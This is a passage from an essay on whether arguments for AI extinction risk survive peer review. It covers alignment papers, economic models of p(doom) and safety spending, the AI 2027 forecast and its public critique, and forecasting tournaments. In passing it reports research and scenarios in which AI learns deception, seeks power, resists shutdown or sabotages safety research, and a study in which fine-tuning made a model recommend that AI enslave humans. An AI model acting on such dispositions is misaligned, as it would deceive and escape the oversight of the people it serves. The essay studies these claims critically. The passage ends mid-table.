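*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, covers more of the argument that AI is dangerous. They argue that AI systems trained by current methods could learn to deceive people because deception earns higher reward, could acquire goals that their developers didn't intend, and could seek power to pursue those goals. They posted the paper in 2022, and the ICLR conference accepted it for 2024. Its argument is mostly conceptual, so its acceptance shows that machine learning referees sometimes approve such arguments.

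In the same year, *Science* published *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many others. It appeared in the most prestigious venue of any of these works but is probably the least useful to someone who wants to test the argument, because it is a four-page policy article that mainly states the dangers and recommends what governments and companies should do.

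Philosophers have examined individual steps in more detail, and they disagree. *Philosophical Studies* ran a special issue on AI safety, with papers that came out online in 2024. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop people from pressing an off switch or get them to press it. J. Dmitri Gallow asked in *Instrumental Divergence* what a very intelligent AI with randomly chosen desires would do, and found some biases in its choices but only modest support for the claim that it would seek power. David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* against the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate. His reasons were that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up all the others, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance.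 This amounts to arguing that *φ* in the growth equation is too low for an explosion.

The newest peer-reviewed work includes experiments. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure computer code and then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, including some that recommended that AI enslave humans. The ICML conference accepted the paper in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026. The results are evidence that training can give a system dispositions its developers never asked for, which is one premise of the arguments about AI's dangers, but nobody could infer a probability of extinction from them.

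These papers respond to one another in places, which is what Cowen wanted from a literature. But most of them test only one step of the argument from today's AI to human extinction, and it is hard to find the whole argument with every step peer-reviewed. The literature is also small. Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

### The economists who kept trying

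Jakub Growiec, a growth theorist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, doesn't fit easily into Cowen's theory of why people worried about AI don't publish. He thinks peer review is the best available way to keep a debate rigorous, and he fears that blog posts and videos will otherwise dominate this one. He had already published one journal article on the subject, *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024), but the next took more effort to publish.

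Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting in exchange for very fast growth. Klaus Prettner works at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, and a Polish public research fund paid for the project. They posted the preprint in March 2025. It breaks the probability of doom into four parts: *p*₁, the chance that transformative AI arrives; *p*₂, the chance that it then takes over decisions from humans; *p*₃, the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing; and *p*₄, the chance that an AI with good goals at first cannot correct them when circumstances change. Then

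p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If arrival and takeover are certain and the other two chances are 10% each, the total is 10% + 9%, or 19%. The model then compares a future without takeover, where the economy grows 1.75% a year, with a risky one where it grows much faster.

By Growiec's account, the two presented the paper at several conferences and seminars and met no real resistance. Seven journals then desk-rejected it. *Futures*, a journal about possible futures, told them the topic was outside its scope. An eighth journal rejected the paper on the advice of two referees, one of whom wrote a report of four short sentences.

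If every journal desk-rejected half of its submissions, as the top five in economics do, and each decided independently, one paper in 128 would be rejected seven times in a row. Such a run is likelier than that here because the decisions were not independent. A paper that falls between economics and computer science will puzzle one editor after another for the same reason. Growiec also suspects that the subject of extinction frightens editors. He has no direct evidence for that, and authors whose papers are accepted easily seldom write about it. Another researcher replied to him that about ten of their papers on transformative AI had passed peer review, after many rejections.

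Growiec reported three of the referees' objections, and they deserve different answers.

Both referees complained that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. This criticism doesn't apply to the main calculation, because the model works out the largest risk worth taking, whatever the actual risk may be. But it is a fair criticism of Growiec and Prettner's conclusions that underinvestment in safety is colossal and that AI without guarantees would probably cut humanity's expected lifespan to mere decades, since those claims depend on the actual risk, which the model doesn't estimate.

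One referee wanted the definitions of alignment and corrigibility (an AI's readiness to have its goals corrected) to come with practical ways of achieving them. This is a strange request to make of two economists, since nobody has solved the problem. A better question would have been how much risk a given amount of money would remove. The model calculates what people would pay to remove the risk entirely, but it has no equation for that.

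The same referee thought it was too absolute to assume that an AI takeover could never be reversed. The objection is reasonable and easy to test. If people had a 90% chance of regaining control before anyone died, a 10% risk would become 1%. Whether that changes the decision depends on the model's threshold for acceptable risk, which changed more than any other number between the first version and the last.

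### What changed between the two versions

*Economic Modelling* published the paper in 2026, according to Growiec's publication list, and the authors posted their replication files that May. Even with the eight rejections, publication came about 14 months after the preprint, partly because desk rejections are quick. Leading economics journals typically need two years or more to accept a paper.

The paper was revised in April 2026, with thanks to two referees and an editor. The two versions can be compared by assuming, for both, a 3% annual discount on the future and 30% annual growth after a takeover.

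| | March 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion in the headline results (*θ*) | 2 | 1.5 |
| Largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting | About 0.001% | 0.28% |
| If extinction is certain, how long it must hold off | 379 years | 196 years |
| Consumption worth giving up every year to remove a 10% immediate risk (*θ* = 1) | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The revised version also adds a table linking its probabilities to public estimates, a case with risks of only 1%, a case in which the danger grows but stays bounded, and a paragraph on limitations. These are the sort of improvements referees ask for. One passage still misprints 0.28% as 0.0028%.

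The acceptable risk rose more than 200-fold because of *θ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. For *θ* above 1, the model's formula for well-being is

*u*(*c*) = (*c*^(1 − *θ*) − 1) / (1 − *θ*),

where *c* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. This has a ceiling. With *θ* at 1.5, no amount of wealth can raise *u* above 2, so people who are already close to 2 have little to gain from a boom and everything to lose from extinction.

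How close people are to the maximum of *u* depends on their starting consumption, and the model's starting level is a weakness that none of the objections Growiec reported addressed. The published results imply that people start at about 47,000 times subsistence. That figure looks like a year's consumption in dollars, which would mean that a person can survive on one dollar a year. At that level, *u* is 99.5% of its maximum. If people instead start at 50 times subsistence, which is closer to life in a rich country, the same equations give an acceptable risk of about 9% rather than 0.28%.

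The change weakens the case for spending money on safety much less. With *θ* at 1, where well-being has no ceiling, people would give up 75% of their consumption each year to remove a 10% risk, instead of 87.5%. The case for never building the technology weakens more, because the risk estimates of many people who worry about AI fall on either side of 9%.

Anyone with the formula can find this in an hour, yet the version revised after review still has it.

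### How much would it be worth spending?

Charles Jones of Stanford, unlike Growiec, is one of the best-known growth economists. His paper *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) was published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. In it he asked how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for growth of 10% a year, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer.

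Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, took the development of AI as given and asked how much to spend on making it safer. He admitted that he first thought the question was too open-ended for standard economics. He approached it through the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

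American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person, more than a year's GDP per head, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of GDP. The sum counts only people alive now, so it doesn't depend on any view about future generations.

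It does assume that the money would remove the whole risk. Jones dropped that assumption in the full model, where a person divides income between consumption and safety. Let *x* be spending on safety, *δ*(*x*) the risk that remains, *V* the value of future life and *β* a discount factor. The person maximizes

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) *β* *V*,

and should keep spending until the last dollar buys as much safety as it costs in lost consumption. In the baseline case the risk starts at 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. The danger arrives after ten years. Jones's answer was to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until then, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The average was 8.1% of GDP, and in a third of the runs the best amount was zero.

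The draft's baseline answer is inconsistent with its own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The draft appears to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. With both in the same units, optimal spending in the baseline model is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%.

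The model still has some use after the correction. Jones cited a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. At a 5% risk, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. At 1%, it is nearly 3% if a future generation as large as the present one is given some weight. But the result now depends heavily on the size of the risk, whereas Jones had presented it as holding under most reasonable assumptions.

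The draft was marked version 0.5, and he thanked Acemoglu, Autor, Korinek and several other economists for comments. It then became a chapter in a University of Chicago Press volume, and its abstract still includes the finding that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Contributors wrote by invitation, so publication there is not the test by strangers that Cowen has in mind. The papers went online before the book came out, and Korinek, who helped organize the conference behind it, told DT Next that there was "some urgency to get things out".

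### Do these models meet the demand?

Jones's model assumes a risk of catastrophe and calculates how much spending that risk would justify. It doesn't model how the world would end, which is what Cowen asked for. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% can accept every equation and still conclude that nothing should be spent on reducing it.

Growiec and Prettner went further and described five ways in which people might die or permanently lose control. In one, the AI maximizes something humans don't need, and resources go to that instead of food. In another, it provides most of what people consume but not something essential, such as oxygen or fresh water, because nobody included it in the goal. The AI could also produce something lethal that its goal wrongly counts as good, fail to notice dangers that build up as the economy grows, or stop working after people have come to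 depend on it.

This covers the step in which people die, which the earlier models of AI progress left out, but Cowen would probably still be dissatisfied. The equations show that an AI with complete control and a goal that omits oxygen would cause extinction, which few people would dispute. They don't show how likely training is to produce such a goal, and no data could yet prove the four probabilities wrong.

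To estimate the risk itself, someone would have to tie those probabilities to things researchers can measure. Experiments like the one on insecure code bear on *p*₃, since they show how often a particular kind of training goes wrong and whether the problem shrinks or grows in more capable systems. Studies of how much authority companies and armies give AI bear on *p*₂. Such measurements are very far removed from an AI that runs the world, so any estimate would still rely heavily on judgment.

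### A journal for the subject

Growiec's troubles led him and his readers to discuss founding a journal, though at that stage it was only a proposal. The journal would have to be mainstream, which in practice means being listed in the big citation indexes and having an official impact factor, because universities use these to judge their staff. One reader thought that a "Journal of Transformative AI" open to many points of view would attract more interest than one named after existential risk.

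A specialist journal would solve the problem of scope, since its editors would have little reason to reject a paper on AI catastrophe as off-topic. But it would take time to earn the standing its supporters want. An impact factor is based on citations to articles the journal published in the previous two years, so a journal that started in 2027 could not have a full one for any year before 2029. Philosophers and economists have already avoided this delay by using special issues and invited volumes, which rely on the reputation of an established journal or publisher.

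Choosing the referees is the harder problem. If the editors chose only people who already think AI is dangerous, Cowen would have good reason to ignore the verdict. They could instead send each alarming paper to at least one competent sceptic, such as Thorstad, and each reassuring paper to someone who is worried, and print the reports alongside the article. For papers that include a model, they could also pay someone to rerun the calculations.

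## Can public criticism online do the work of referees?

Most online essays about AI are never refereed. If anyone checks them, it is usually a stranger working in their spare time. Tyler Cowen and Zvi Mowshowitz drew opposite lessons from one such check, a physicist's criticism of the forecast behind *AI 2027*. The people involved argued in public, so readers can see who found which mistake and when.

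The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI can do all the company's programming by March 2027. China steals a copy of an earlier version. OpenBrain's AI then improves itself so fast that within about a year it far surpasses the best humans at every mental task. When staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company switches to a safer design and people survive.

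In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said he and his co-authors wanted to give other people something concrete to dispute. A reader could point to an event in *AI 2027* and say it wouldn't happen. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, and nearly a million people visited the website within weeks.

### The forecast behind the story

The website also had five research appendices. One of them, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), explained why 2027 was a plausible date and estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". It defined this as an AI that does the work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

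Lifland and Jurkovic started from measurements by METR, which times skilled people on programming tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. In March 2025 the best system completed 80% of tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. METR had found that time horizons doubled every 7 months since 2019, but every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

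Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland thought it needed one of ten years. Jurkovic gave a 40% chance, and Lifland a 45% chance, to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Both gave most of the remaining probability to ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. With Lifland's numbers, the model's median date was August 2027.

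A second, more complicated model gave slightly later dates. After allowing for influences outside both models, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch contributed their own median of 2033 and explained their doubts in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*. So none of the overall forecasts had 2027 as its median. The year 2027 was one of the most likely single years, which is a weaker claim because most of the probability can still fall in later years.

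### A curve that always reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as "titotal" published a critique almost as long as the appendix. The appendix had hardly any equations, so titotal read the simulation code and worked out what the superexponential assumption implies.

Let *T* be the length of the first doubling period, and let each later period be *r* times as long as the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is

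*T*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*n* − 1)) = *T*(1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*).

With *r* at 0.9, *r*^*n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total never exceeds 10*T*, even with infinitely many doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI can therefore do tasks of any length after 45 months, by December 2028. The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, which makes the date earlier.

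The starting point doesn't affect that limit. The table leaves out the research speed-up and counts a year as 2,000 hours of work.

| Growth in time horizon | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 15 minutes to 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| From 15 minutes to 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
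| From 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, starting from an AI 60 billion times less capable delays the arrival date by only eight months. When a Reddit user ran the simulation itself with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The curve also made the authors' own disagreement almost irrelevant, because AI crossed Lifland's threshold only eight months after Jurkovic's, even though Lifland's was 80 times higher.

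Lifland and his colleagues replied in full in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They argued that the nanosecond test changes the starting time horizon but wrongly keeps the first doubling period fixed. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, then a much weaker AI should also improve much more slowly. This is a good answer, because if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, extending that rule backwards from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds gives a first doubling period of about 16 years, and the projected time horizon then takes 163 years to become infinite.

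But it doesn't make the 2028 date any more secure. That date depends on the current doubling period, which Lifland and Jurkovic took from a few recent measurements, and on the 10%, which they chose by judgment. Their original model treated the 10% as certain, though Lifland had added some uncertainty about it in an update shortly before the critique appeared. At 5%, the limit is 90 months rather than 45, and at 15% it is 30 months.

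Lifland and Jurkovic also defended letting the curve reach infinity. METR measures a task by how long it takes a person, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon. If such an AI is possible, the curve must at some point grow faster than an exponential, but this argument doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Lifland later estimated how hard various doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve, and found that the model was too aggressive for short tasks. He expected substantial acceleration to begin when AI could do tasks lasting weeks or months, whereas he and Jurkovic had started the curve when AI could do tasks lasting 15 minutes.

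### Past data and a misleading graph

Anyone can test a forecasting model by running it backwards and comparing the result with what happened. The authors had not done this, so titotal did. The model multiplied the speed of research by a factor for AI's help. This factor was about 1.1 in early 2025, and Lifland estimated it would be 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Running the model back to 2022 gave a factor of about 0.6, which would mean that researchers with AI tools were then slower than researchers without them.

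The critique blamed an unjustified equation, but the cause turned out to be a coding mistake. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the extra help, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, and then add 1. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the factor should have been

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87,

but the code gave

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

Fixing this moved the median back by nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit past measurements much better. The authors admitted that this was partly luck, since they had not checked the fit before publishing.

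A good fit would not have proved much anyway. The critique included two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, that matched METR's 11 data points about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of only a few months. The authors it criticized agreed with this part and said it would have suited their own blog.

They also had to apologise for a graph. The website and their social media posts showed a smooth curve that rose through METR's data to a superhuman coder in 2027. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, although the model used 10%. After several weeks of questions, titotal learned that the authors had drawn the curve to give a rough idea, rather than producing it with the model. The original graph also showed the newest system's horizon at twice its measured length and left out two early systems.

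Alexander and Kokotajlo had meanwhile pointed out that new AI systems were landing near this curve, though Kokotajlo said it was far too early to draw conclusions. In the *Response to titotal's critique*, the authors reported that the graph had its own bug, which they had found only recently. They added that the model's real curve was lower in 2025, so new results would have looked even better against it. Even so, people who thought they were seeing the forecast tested were comparing the data with a curve that was not the model's.

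### What the authors changed

The forecasters paid $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson, who had reported problems earlier without writing a long post. They withdrew one argument for the curve, added a warning that the forecast relied heavily on judgment, and dropped from their next model a benchmark step that titotal had called pointless. Addressing all the bugs and weaknesses the two critics raised, plus a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

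But they kept the superexponential curve. Lifland told Filan that he now gave it about a 90% chance, twice the original figure, though his estimate of how quickly the doublings speed up had a wide range.

The two sides also disagreed about what such a model is for. The critique warned against basing major decisions on a model without strong theoretical support or a good fit to existing data, and said some people had done so with this one. The forecasters replied that everyone relies on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to assume something about how soon AI will transform the labour market, because the degree takes a whole career to pay off. They thought a flawed model plus intuition was better than intuition alone.

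That is only true if the model adds something to the intuition. One forum reader thought that if the authors had chosen a sensitive function and its settings by intuition, they might as well have drawn the graph by hand. The reader still gave the forecast some weight, but as the opinion of smart people with a good record rather than as a measured trend. Lifland did learn from the exercise. He told Filan that his median for broadly superhuman AI moved from the mid-2030s to about 2031 after he worked on the first model, though some of that shift may have come from the bug.

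### Was this peer review?

Cowen felt vindicated by the critique, and on Marginal Revolution he dismissed the authors' first, shorter reply as "a not very good non-response". Mowshowitz thought the critique was itself peer review and accepted several of its points, including that the model needed more uncertainty throughout. But he thought most other claims about AI's future would fail much faster under the same scrutiny.

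A commenter on Mowshowitz's post replied that he had misunderstood what journals do. An independent editor can hold a paper back until its authors have dealt with the referees' criticisms. Nobody had that power here, and the commenter was not satisfied with the authors' reasons for accepting some criticisms and ignoring others. The commenter thought most readers of *AI 2027* would never see the critique and would assume from the many pages of supporting analysis that the authors knew what they were doing. The commenter added that peer review doesn't prevent public criticism later, so the authors could have had both.

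The appendices impressed people. A forum user named Manuel recommended *AI 2027* as the most well-researched report of its kind that Manuel knew of. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, dismissed the story as fiction in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, though he called the appendix on the timeline model thoughtful and its argument decent. He objected to METR's data and to the assumption that exponential trends continue, but he did not mention that the model's curve reaches infinity.

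Marcus's essay, which no referee had checked either, also had a weak calculation. He supposed that the story needed eight unlikely things to happen, gave each a 5% chance and multiplied the chances to get about 4 in 100 billion. He assumed for simplicity that the eight were independent. But if AI made the first few breakthroughs on schedule, the later ones would become much more likely. If the first had a 5% chance and each of the others had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all eight would be about 1%.

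It is hard to say how much a journal would have helped. The appendix stated in words that each doubling takes 10% less time, so a mathematically trained referee should have noticed the problem, although referees often miss obvious errors. A good referee would also have asked for a comparison with past data, which would have exposed the impossible figures for 2022 and probably led to the discovery of the bug. But with the average wait at a leading economics journal, a paper submitted in April 2025 would have been accepted after April 2027, by which time OpenBrain already has a superhuman coder in the scenario.

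### Critics go where the readers are

At first titotal meant to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail. But it kept spreading, and one video about it got millions of views, so titotal decided to look at the code. Mowshowitz thought this was a sensible way to decide what to check. Choosing this way directs effort towards the arguments that influence the most people, but the checking starts only after those arguments have spread.

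Very few readers check anything this closely. Kokotajlo said that about a hundred people from companies, universities, non-profits and government had commented before publication, and none of them seems to have stopped the mistakes. They may have read mostly the story, since Lifland was still working on the forecast up to the deadline. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author did experiment with the code and found the superexponential curve suspicious enough to set its probability to about zero, but still missed how strange the curve was. Lifland told Filan that, given all the attention, he was disappointed by how little good work had built on the scenario or argued with it.

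Two of the nearly one million visitors in the first weeks earned payments for finding mistakes. At that rate, an essay with 10,000 readers would have about a 2% chance of attracting one such critic. The real chance is probably higher, because an essay is easier to check than a simulation. Still, an argument may go unrefuted online because nobody has checked it. A paper sent to referees gets two or three careful readers even if its subject is obscure.

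Critics also make mistakes, and public criticism can correct those too. The critique at first said that the write-up left out an important number. The authors pointed out that it was there, and titotal apologised. Another passage says that the model makes the step from one-month to two-month tasks 60% easier than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. The model makes each doubling 10% easier than the last, and there are about five doublings between a day and a month. Since 0.9⁵ is 0.59, the step is about 40% easier.

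### Reviews by invitation

Some authors and funders have tried forms of review that fall between journal refereeing and online comments. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith wrote a long report for the funder Open Philanthropy on whether AI systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Open Philanthropy asked for reviews, and Carlsmith (2021) collected a dozen of them in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with his responses to some of the comments.

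Carlsmith had divided the argument into six premises. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%.

Most of the reviewers gave their own numbers. The table shows three of the premises and the overall risk.

| | Advanced AI is feasible by 2070 | It is hard to make it safe | Failures end in human disempowerment | Overall risk |
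|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo and Thorstad nearly agreed on when advanced AI would be feasible, but their overall estimates differed by a factor of about three million. Most of the gap comes from the other two premises in the table. A journal editor would have had to reduce these opinions to a decision to accept or reject. Readers of the reviews can see where competent people disagree, although they still have to decide whom to believe.

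The reviewers questioned the method too. Kokotajlo's own six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%. He worried that splitting an argument into many steps can make its conclusion look too unlikely, which is roughly what went wrong in Marcus's calculation. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) wrote that the report was clear and well reasoned but that 5% was much too low.

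Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith and chose his reviewers, so the reviewers lacked the independence of referees picked by a journal editor. They also couldn't block publication. But Open Philanthropy invited people likely to disagree, including Thorstad and the philosopher David Wallace, who put the risk at 2%. It later paid for 21 superforecasters to review the report.

After *AI 2027* came out, a climate scientist suggested a stricter rule, that authors should have to persuade a group of experts, including sceptics, to vouch for the rigour of such a frightening scenario before releasing it. Kokotajlo preferred to publish sceptics' critiques alongside the work, and said his group might do some version of that in future. The timeline appendix had already done something close to this by printing FutureSearch's later dates beside the authors' own.

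Much of the debate about AI risk takes place on LessWrong, a forum that reviews its old posts. Every winter since 2019, its users have nominated, reviewed and voted on posts from the previous calendar year. By the time of the review, readers can see whether an idea led anywhere. Posts from 2025, including titotal's critique, are due for review in the winter of 2026–27. But the voters are the forum's own members, and they may vote for a post because it is useful or influential, even if it is wrong.

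### Do the critics all come from the same circle?

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues made a broader criticism in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), published in the peer-reviewed journal *First Monday*. They studied the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that several overlapping groups, inspired by effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good) and the study of existential risk, had merged into one community. In their view, the way it recruits people and the way it produces knowledge reinforce each other.

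If they are right, a crowd of online commenters provides fewer independent checks than it seems to. The group of people who write and review these arguments can be very small. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027*, were two of Carlsmith's dozen reviewers, and Lifland also checked titotal's critique for factual errors before it came out.

A defender of the forums could answer that they rewarded an outsider for attacking one of the community's most celebrated works. The critique had 273 points on LessWrong when Mowshowitz wrote about it, more than any of his own posts had received. Close-knit groups with shared funders and assumptions are also common in universities. Describing how a community forms its beliefs does not show that those beliefs are false.

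This is a better answer to the charge that the community ignores criticism than to the charge that its members think alike. Lifland became more confident in the disputed curve. Some insiders also feel less free to criticize than titotal did. *Doing EA Better* (2023), a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, called for more outside expertise and more respect for peer review. The group of members who wrote it stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and funding.

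### Which mistakes each system catches

The history of the timeline forecast allows a rough comparison. The last column is a guess, since no referee ever saw the forecast.

| Problem | Who found it | Would a referee have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| The curve reaches infinity on a date that ignores the starting point | titotal and a Reddit user | Probably, from the written description |
| Nobody had compared the model with the past | titotal | Probably |
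| The code exaggerated AI's help with research | titotal saw the symptom, and the authors found the cause | Only after asking for that comparison or running the code |
| The public graph did not come from the model | titotal, by questioning the authors | No, because it was publicity |
| The graph's formula had a bug | The authors, months later | No |

Referees are well placed to notice what a manuscript lacks, such as an equation, a test against past data or a reference to earlier research. An editor can then refuse to publish until the author supplies it. Public critics are better at finding problems that take a determined person weeks to uncover, such as errors in the code. They can also examine the graphs that authors post on social media, which no journal would send to a referee.

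Public criticism and peer review both find it harder to deal with an assumption that critics can see but nobody can test. METR's programming tasks come with clear instructions and automatic tests, and several forum readers doubted that success on them shows much about real AI research. A referee might have raised the same objection. The authors could have told the readers or the referee that nobody had better data, and the forecast would have stayed much the same.

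To find the other mistakes, the authors could have looked for a critic sooner. They offered their bounty to the public when they released the forecast, and paid $1,000 for two people's work. If they had offered the same money a month earlier to a physicist who didn't know them, they might have fixed the worst problems before a million people visited the website.

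## Do forecasters, markets and past predictions give a better test?

Referees and online critics can find mistakes in an argument about 2040, but they can't yet check whether its predictions are right. When Cowen put the burden of proof on the worriers, he pointed to two other tests, saying that superforecasters mostly don't share their fears and that market prices don't support them. Both tests have an advantage over peer review, because a bad forecaster gets a bad score and a bad investor loses money, while an anonymous referee who misjudges a paper usually faces no penalty. The dates of many older predictions about AI have also passed, so readers can check who was right.

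### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters together with experts on AI, nuclear war, climate and disease, to see whether they could agree on the chance of a global disaster. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, split about evenly between the two groups. Over four months they made forecasts, debated them and revised them. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Because a correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded, they also paid participants for correctly guessing what others would predict.

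Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that superforecasters gave a 0.4% chance that AI would cut the human population below 5,000 by 2100, while the experts gave 3%. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. The organizers went back to a few participants in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, and most didn't want to change their answers.

Waiting won't show which group to trust either. If people are still around in 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.6% chance and the experts 97%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03 (99.6/97), so the outcome would be almost no evidence for trusting one group over the other.

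Several participants thought the discussion was thin. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and complained that the organizers had spread the debate over 59 questions. Many of the other superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a participant on the other side of the debate wrote that most of the worried people had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. Another recalled that only about a third of one group joined the discussion, and that one member thought a catastrophe was impossible unless God decided to end the world.

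By these accounts, few people in the tournament examined the argument as carefully as Cowen wants referees to, so the 0.4% figure is closer to a poll of good forecasters than to a review of the case for AI risk.

But the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk were only partly due to expecting AI to stall. The organizers later asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in every area, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate rose only from 0.38% to 1%. Much of their disagreement with the experts was therefore about what such an AI would do.

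### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller exercise only on AI, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent part of April and May 2023 working with 11 people who were worried about AI risk. By the end, neither group had moved much towards the other. The sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%.

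The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow their 20-point gap by only about one point. The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance, and the worriers 40%, that AI would do severe harm, such as causing a major fall in population or in people's well-being.

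These results show that capable people can reject a forecast that breaks with consensus without finding a mistaken step in it. Most predictions that a new technology will change everything have failed, so it is reasonable to start from a very low probability and demand unusual evidence before raising it. A referee who starts from the same low probability can recommend rejection in good faith without identifying an error, and writing a better paper would do little to change that.

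People worried about AI were just as hard to persuade. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He thought he should defer to the experts and superforecasters in a forecasting tournament, but he could only bring himself to lower his estimate to 20–25%. He joked that he was following their example, since they hadn't deferred to each other.

### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

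The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists four results in AI and the probability each group gave to each one. Three are scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

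| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
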